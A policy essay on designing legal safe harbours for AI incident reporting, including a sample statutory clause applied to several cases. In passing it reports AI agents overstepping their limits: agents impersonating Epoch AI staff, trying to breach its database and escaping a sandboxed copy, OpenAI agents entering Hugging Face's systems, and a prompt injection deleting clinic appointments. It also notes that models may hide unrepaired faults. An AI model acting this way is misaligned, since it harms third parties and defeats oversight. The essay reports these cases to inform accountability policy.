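A confidential system may hold reports showing that the same fault has injured people in ten places, while each victim believes theirs is the only case. The Society of Environmental Journalists has asked whether self-audit policies should shield information about potentially serious pollution. AI policy has a similar problem. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the safety process the US government is developing with AI companies remain confidential.

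This objection applies more to confidentiality than to use protection. A government could publish a report in full and still forbid anyone to use it in court. It could also publish only the facts that reveal a pattern. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some access to their data, and researchers have searched the US drug regulator's database for unnoticed dangerous drug interactions. Companies would still resist full publication, because plaintiffs could use a published report to work out where to look for other evidence.

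Immunity from lawsuits gives companies less reason to fear publication. But lawsuits uncover patterns, as Teachout's example of the drug companies shows. A plaintiff's lawyer who demands a developer's records may find nine earlier cases that the developer never reported. If immunity prevents the lawsuit, the lawyer never sees those records.

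## How would an AI safe harbour be written and applied?

A workable safe harbour would probably require companies to report serious harm and invite them to report near misses. If a company reported promptly and fixed the fault, nobody could use the report against it. Several groups have published designs, but these designs leave most of the terms to whoever writes the law. Those terms determine which companies get protection and what people harmed can still prove.

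### What the published designs offer

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Its six other recommendations would change what the pilot had to do. Companies would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to keep specified data, make it easier to tell whose agent caused an incident, and carry out repair plans that someone else checks. The brief's summary does not say whether the pilot would protect companies from regulators, lawsuits or both.

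*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting companies from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". A court could read that phrase as covering only the act of sending a report, which is the kind of protection American banks have when they tell the authorities about suspicious transactions. A court could also read the phrase as covering whatever the report reveals, which would be close to immunity. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would gain from the broader reading.

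*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes the voluntary national hub that Robusto's memo promoted. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Companies that reported could get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports, provided they let the hub share a redacted version of their own. The hub would offer confidentiality but not use protection or immunity. Its staff might pass reports to the Justice Department and the FTC, and the proposal says only that "steps should be taken to minimize retribution", without specifying those steps.

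*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting auditors and safety researchers who examine a company and act in good faith. Auditors must also follow established best practices. This protection would not by itself help a developer that reports its own failure. But the paper also proposes that serious incidents trigger a new review, and an auditor who fears a lawsuit may write a less useful one.

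| Design | What would it protect? | On what conditions? | What does it leave open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's pilot | Companies that report early and candidly | Alongside duties to preserve data and repair faults | Whether it binds regulators, courts or both |
| *Responsible Reporting* | Companies that take part in a reporting scheme | Legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting | Whether it covers the incident or only the report |
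| National hub | Reporters' identities and confidential details; employees' jobs | Voluntary report; sharing a redacted version earns access to others' data | What agencies may do with a report they receive |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Good-faith auditors and safety researchers | Auditors follow established best practices | How to protect a developer's own report |

### A duty for serious harm, an invitation for near misses

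A law can require some incident reports and make others voluntary. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) supports a combination of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Separate rules for each type would ease the conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim describe.

After a serious injury, somebody outside the company usually knows that something went wrong, so the authorities have a reasonable chance of catching a company that stays silent, and a penalty for silence can work. The injured person also needs the report as evidence. After a near miss, there may be no outsider who knows and no victim who needs the report. A penalty for silence would be hard to enforce, while a promise of protection deprives nobody of compensation at that point.

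GovAI would nevertheless make it compulsory to report near misses. A voluntary scheme may attract only companies that were already open, and European aviation shows that a duty to report can work alongside protection for those who do. But AI agents make many small mistakes, and a company would have to judge which of them could have caused harm. The duty would be easiest to enforce for near misses that leave a clear trace, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test environment meant to be closed.

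Whichever approach the law takes, companies will have a reason to describe serious incidents as near misses. The law should therefore apply the rules that fit the event, whatever the company called it. A company that misdescribed the event by honest mistake should still get credit for the date of its first report.

### Who may report, and about what?

The law could protect reports only from frontier developers, which hold the most detailed logs and are few enough for a small office to get to know them all. The law could instead protect reports from anyone who builds or runs an AI system, as well as from employees and the public.

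*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for wider coverage. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloaded model may never see what it does on someone else's machine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families helped to find others. A pilot could offer use protection to any company that builds or runs an AI system and accept tips from everyone else. Employees would need protection from retaliation, since use protection for their employer would not stop it from firing them.

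A safe harbour could select events using a test based on harm or one based on control, and the two would treat the visa applications differently. A harm test is easier for a company to apply and focuses on what matters to victims, while a control test catches more failures before anyone gets hurt.

However, NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions that an attacker directed from the federal definition of a control incident. If a hidden instruction in a booking request made the clinic's agent delete its appointments, the event would not count, even though patients could miss the same treatments. A law that used both tests would cover more of the important failures, but it would also lead to more arguments about definitions.

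### Who receives the report, and how soon?

Companies would probably speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them, such as NIST, but a regulator could order a repair immediately. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities a government recipient needs: secure systems, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. NIST has the technical competence but cannot order a company to do anything. Its AI centre's independence is also in doubt because officials were asked to report informally to the White House.

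A regulator could keep reports away from its own enforcement staff. SB 53 has a limited version of this rule. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports about developers' internal use of frontier models to staff with "a specific need to know". Even a strict rule would have to list the outside agencies that could receive a report, or it would have the same weakness as the national hub.

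The reporting deadline could run from when the company learned of the event or from when it should have known. The second rule encourages companies to monitor their agents properly but, like the FAA's ten-day limit, it could deny protection to those that search old logs and find an event they missed.

The law could start the reporting deadline when a company has actual knowledge of an incident, but require companies to search their logs every month. For near misses, it could also replace individual deadlines with regular batch reports. Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) proposes quarterly near-miss reports alongside 72-hour and 30-day deadlines.

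### What does the company get, and what does it owe?

A legislature that chooses use protection over immunity must also decide whether to protect only the report or also any evidence found through it. Protecting that evidence too, as the FAA does for pilots, lets a company be candid without helping plaintiffs build a case against it. But lawyers would then argue over where each piece of evidence came from, and in a case like the clinic's the protection could amount to immunity. Protecting only the report is safer for victims but makes companies more guarded in what they disclose.

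In return, the company should repair the fault. A fixed deadline, such as the EPA's 60 days, is easy to enforce, but one agreed case by case suits AI better, because retraining a model can take longer than correcting a line of code, and a model that appears repaired may only have learned to hide the behaviour. GovAI's follow-up checks would help detect this, but they require staff who can distinguish a repaired model from one that hides the fault.

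The company should also preserve evidence. The rule could require it to keep everything, so that investigators don't later find that a log they need is missing. But complete logs are expensive and may contain customers' personal data. GovAI prefers a specified list, which is cheaper and lets companies prepare, though it may omit the record that explains an unfamiliar failure. Either rule makes use protection fairer, because victims can demand the logs even when they can't use the report itself.

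### Exclusions and injured parties

The law could deny protection for gross negligence, or only for specific acts, such as lying in a report or intending the harm. Excluding gross negligence would be easier to defend to the public after a disaster. But the term is vague, and a company with only days to decide whether to report may not know if it would be protected. A list of acts is more predictable, though a very careless company might keep its protection.

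A safe harbour's exclusion for crimes needs careful wording. The Justice Department said in a memo on 3 December 2026 that it would "investigate and prosecute" misconduct involving AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). If the safe harbour excluded only crimes that a person intended, it would still cover an agent's accidental intrusions, whereas one with an exclusion as broad as NASA's might not.

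Someone also has to notify the people affected. The company can do this fastest. The office that receives the report would be slower but more neutral, and it could connect victims of the same fault. Either way, the law must specify whether recipients can use the notice in court. The company will write cautiously if they can, but if they can't, victims may be unable to use the only document written for them. It seems better to give victims a short factual notice they can use in court and to put the candid analysis in a separate, protected report.

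### Publishing lessons and setting an end date

The receiving office could publish an account of each important failure or only an annual summary. An annual summary would make the companies harder to identify, but individual accounts are more useful, as an episode in October 2026 shows.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes what happened when Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for test answers that did not exist. They impersonated its staff and tried to break into its database. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one.

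Both organisations published accounts, although no regulator required it. Trajectory's described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Another company could act on that detail by arranging cover when a manager is absent, but an annual summary would probably have reduced it to "insufficient supervision". Neely thinks each organisation was open partly because it knew the other would publish. A developer does not face that pressure if the victim has not noticed the incident, so publication by default matters more in those cases.

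The last choice is between a law that expires unless Congress renews it and a permanent law with compulsory reviews. An end date forces legislators to look at the results and makes it easier to drop a scheme that has failed, but it can leave companies unsure whether the law will continue. Congress's latest extension of the 2015 sharing law, approved on 2 September 2026, set an expiry date only 100 days away (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, 2026). A permanent law avoids this uncertainty, but companies that benefit from it will lobby against changes. Under either option, reports already sent should stay protected.

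### An illustrative clause

The clause below illustrates one set of choices, and no legislature has proposed it. Congress would have to enact it, because no agency could bind the courts.

1. A company that builds or runs an AI system must report to the Incident Office within 72 hours of learning that the system has killed or seriously injured someone, or has entered another organisation's computers without permission.
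2. The company may report any other incident, near miss or flaw within ten days of learning of it.
3. Nobody may use a report sent on time as evidence against the company. Everyone may still use the company's other records, its employees' testimony and anything the report leads them to.
4. No regulator may fine the company over an event reported on time under paragraph 2.
5. The company must preserve its logs and repair the fault by a date agreed with the Office. If it misses that date, or puts the system back to work before repairing it, paragraphs 3 and 4 stop applying.
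6. Paragraphs 3 and 4 do not protect a company that intended the harm, lied in its report, or reported after a journalist, a victim or an authority had asked it about the event.
7. Within 72 hours of learning of the event, the company must tell anyone harmed, and the owner of any computer entered, what happened. They may use that notice in court.
8. The Office must publish the lessons of each report within 90 days of the repair, without naming the company.
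9. Paragraphs 2 to 4 expire after five years unless Congress renews them following an independent review. Reports already sent stay protected.

### Applying it to three cases

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models entered another company's computers, so paragraph 1 would have required a report. The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI learned that the agents were its own. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, and a report that day would have been on time if OpenAI had learned this on 18 July or later.

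Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Under paragraph 6, OpenAI would lose protection only if somebody had asked it about the event. A stricter rule that excluded any event already in the news would have removed protection for disclosing whose model it was, the most useful fact OpenAI had to add.

Paragraph 5 could matter more. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted its tests two days later. Suppose OpenAI had reported the compromised tool as a near miss on 6 July, and the agents had then escaped again through the same weakness. OpenAI would have lost its protection because it restarted its tests before properly repairing the tool, and Hugging Face could have used the near-miss report in court.

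The clause protects only what a company sends to the Office, so it would not have stopped LASST from quoting the technical report that OpenAI published in August. A cautious company might therefore put its candid analysis in the confidential report and publish less.

Anthropic's report of the visa applications would probably be voluntary under paragraph 2, because the form was on a public website and the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported on 8 October, so it met the ten-day limit only if it learned of the applications on or after 28 September. The White House task force put the discovery in "late September", so it is unclear whether Anthropic reported in time.

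The clause would at least settle whether the report was voluntary, because only the events in paragraph 1 would be compulsory.

**The firm that waited.** A hypothetical firm sells an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses. On 10 January 2027 its engineers discover that the agent pays forged invoices if they look urgent enough. They file a bug ticket, but managers postpone the repair. In April a bakery loses $80,000 this way. On 9 July a journalist asks the firm about the fault. The firm reports the fault to the Office on 10 July, and the story appears the next day.

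The ten days ended on 20 January, so the report is 171 days late. Paragraph 6 would exclude it anyway, because the journalist had already called. The bakery can use the report, and a regulator can fine the firm.

The type of protection affects the results much more if the law is carelessly drafted. The table assumes that the report qualifies in all three cases, including the invented one.

| Case | With use protection | With immunity |
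|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face can sue for the cost of rebuilding its machines, using its own logs and OpenAI's other records | Hugging Face bears the cost |
| Visa applications | The government can still act on the applications in its own files | The government cannot penalise Anthropic |
| Invented firm | The bakery can sue, using its bank records and the January bug ticket | The bakery bears the $80,000 loss |

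A mistake in an immunity law harms the bakery more than the same mistake in a use-protection law, because the bakery loses its whole case rather than the use of one document. A legislature could tighten the conditions for immunity, but the bakery would then have to pay lawyers to prove that the firm had reported too late.

Immunity is easiest to defend for the visa applications, because nobody needs compensation. Paragraph 4 therefore offers near-immunity, but only from fines and only for events that are not on the compulsory list.

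### How would anyone know that a pilot was failing?

The Office should decide what would count as failure before the first report arrives. Several warning signs would be fairly easy to measure:

- Most reports only repeat facts that were already public.
- Companies tend to report just before a news story or a lawsuit.
- One company sends most of the reports, or nearly all of them concern paperwork.
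- The same fault returns after a company has declared it repaired.
- Other developers receive the published lessons but change nothing.
- Victims lose cases they could have won with a report that the company would have written anyway.

To check for the first sign, the Office could compare each report with what was already public when it arrived. If 40 of 50 reports added no new cause, date or safeguard, the companies would be receiving protection while providing almost no new information.

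A small number of reports could mean either few incidents or many unreported ones. Independent auditors could help show which. Suppose companies report 12 incidents in a year, and auditors who search a sample of logs without seeing the reports find 10. If three incidents appear on both lists, the companies reported 30% of what the auditors found, which suggests that their 12 reports came from a total of roughly 40 incidents. The estimate would be too low if both groups tended to find the same obvious cases.

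Aviation gives an idea of what a good reporting rate is. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. A dead bird on a runway is much easier to notice than an AI agent briefly accessing someone else's server, so a pilot AI safe harbour could fall well short of 91% and still be useful. It would be failing if outsiders kept discovering serious incidents that companies had known about and not reported.
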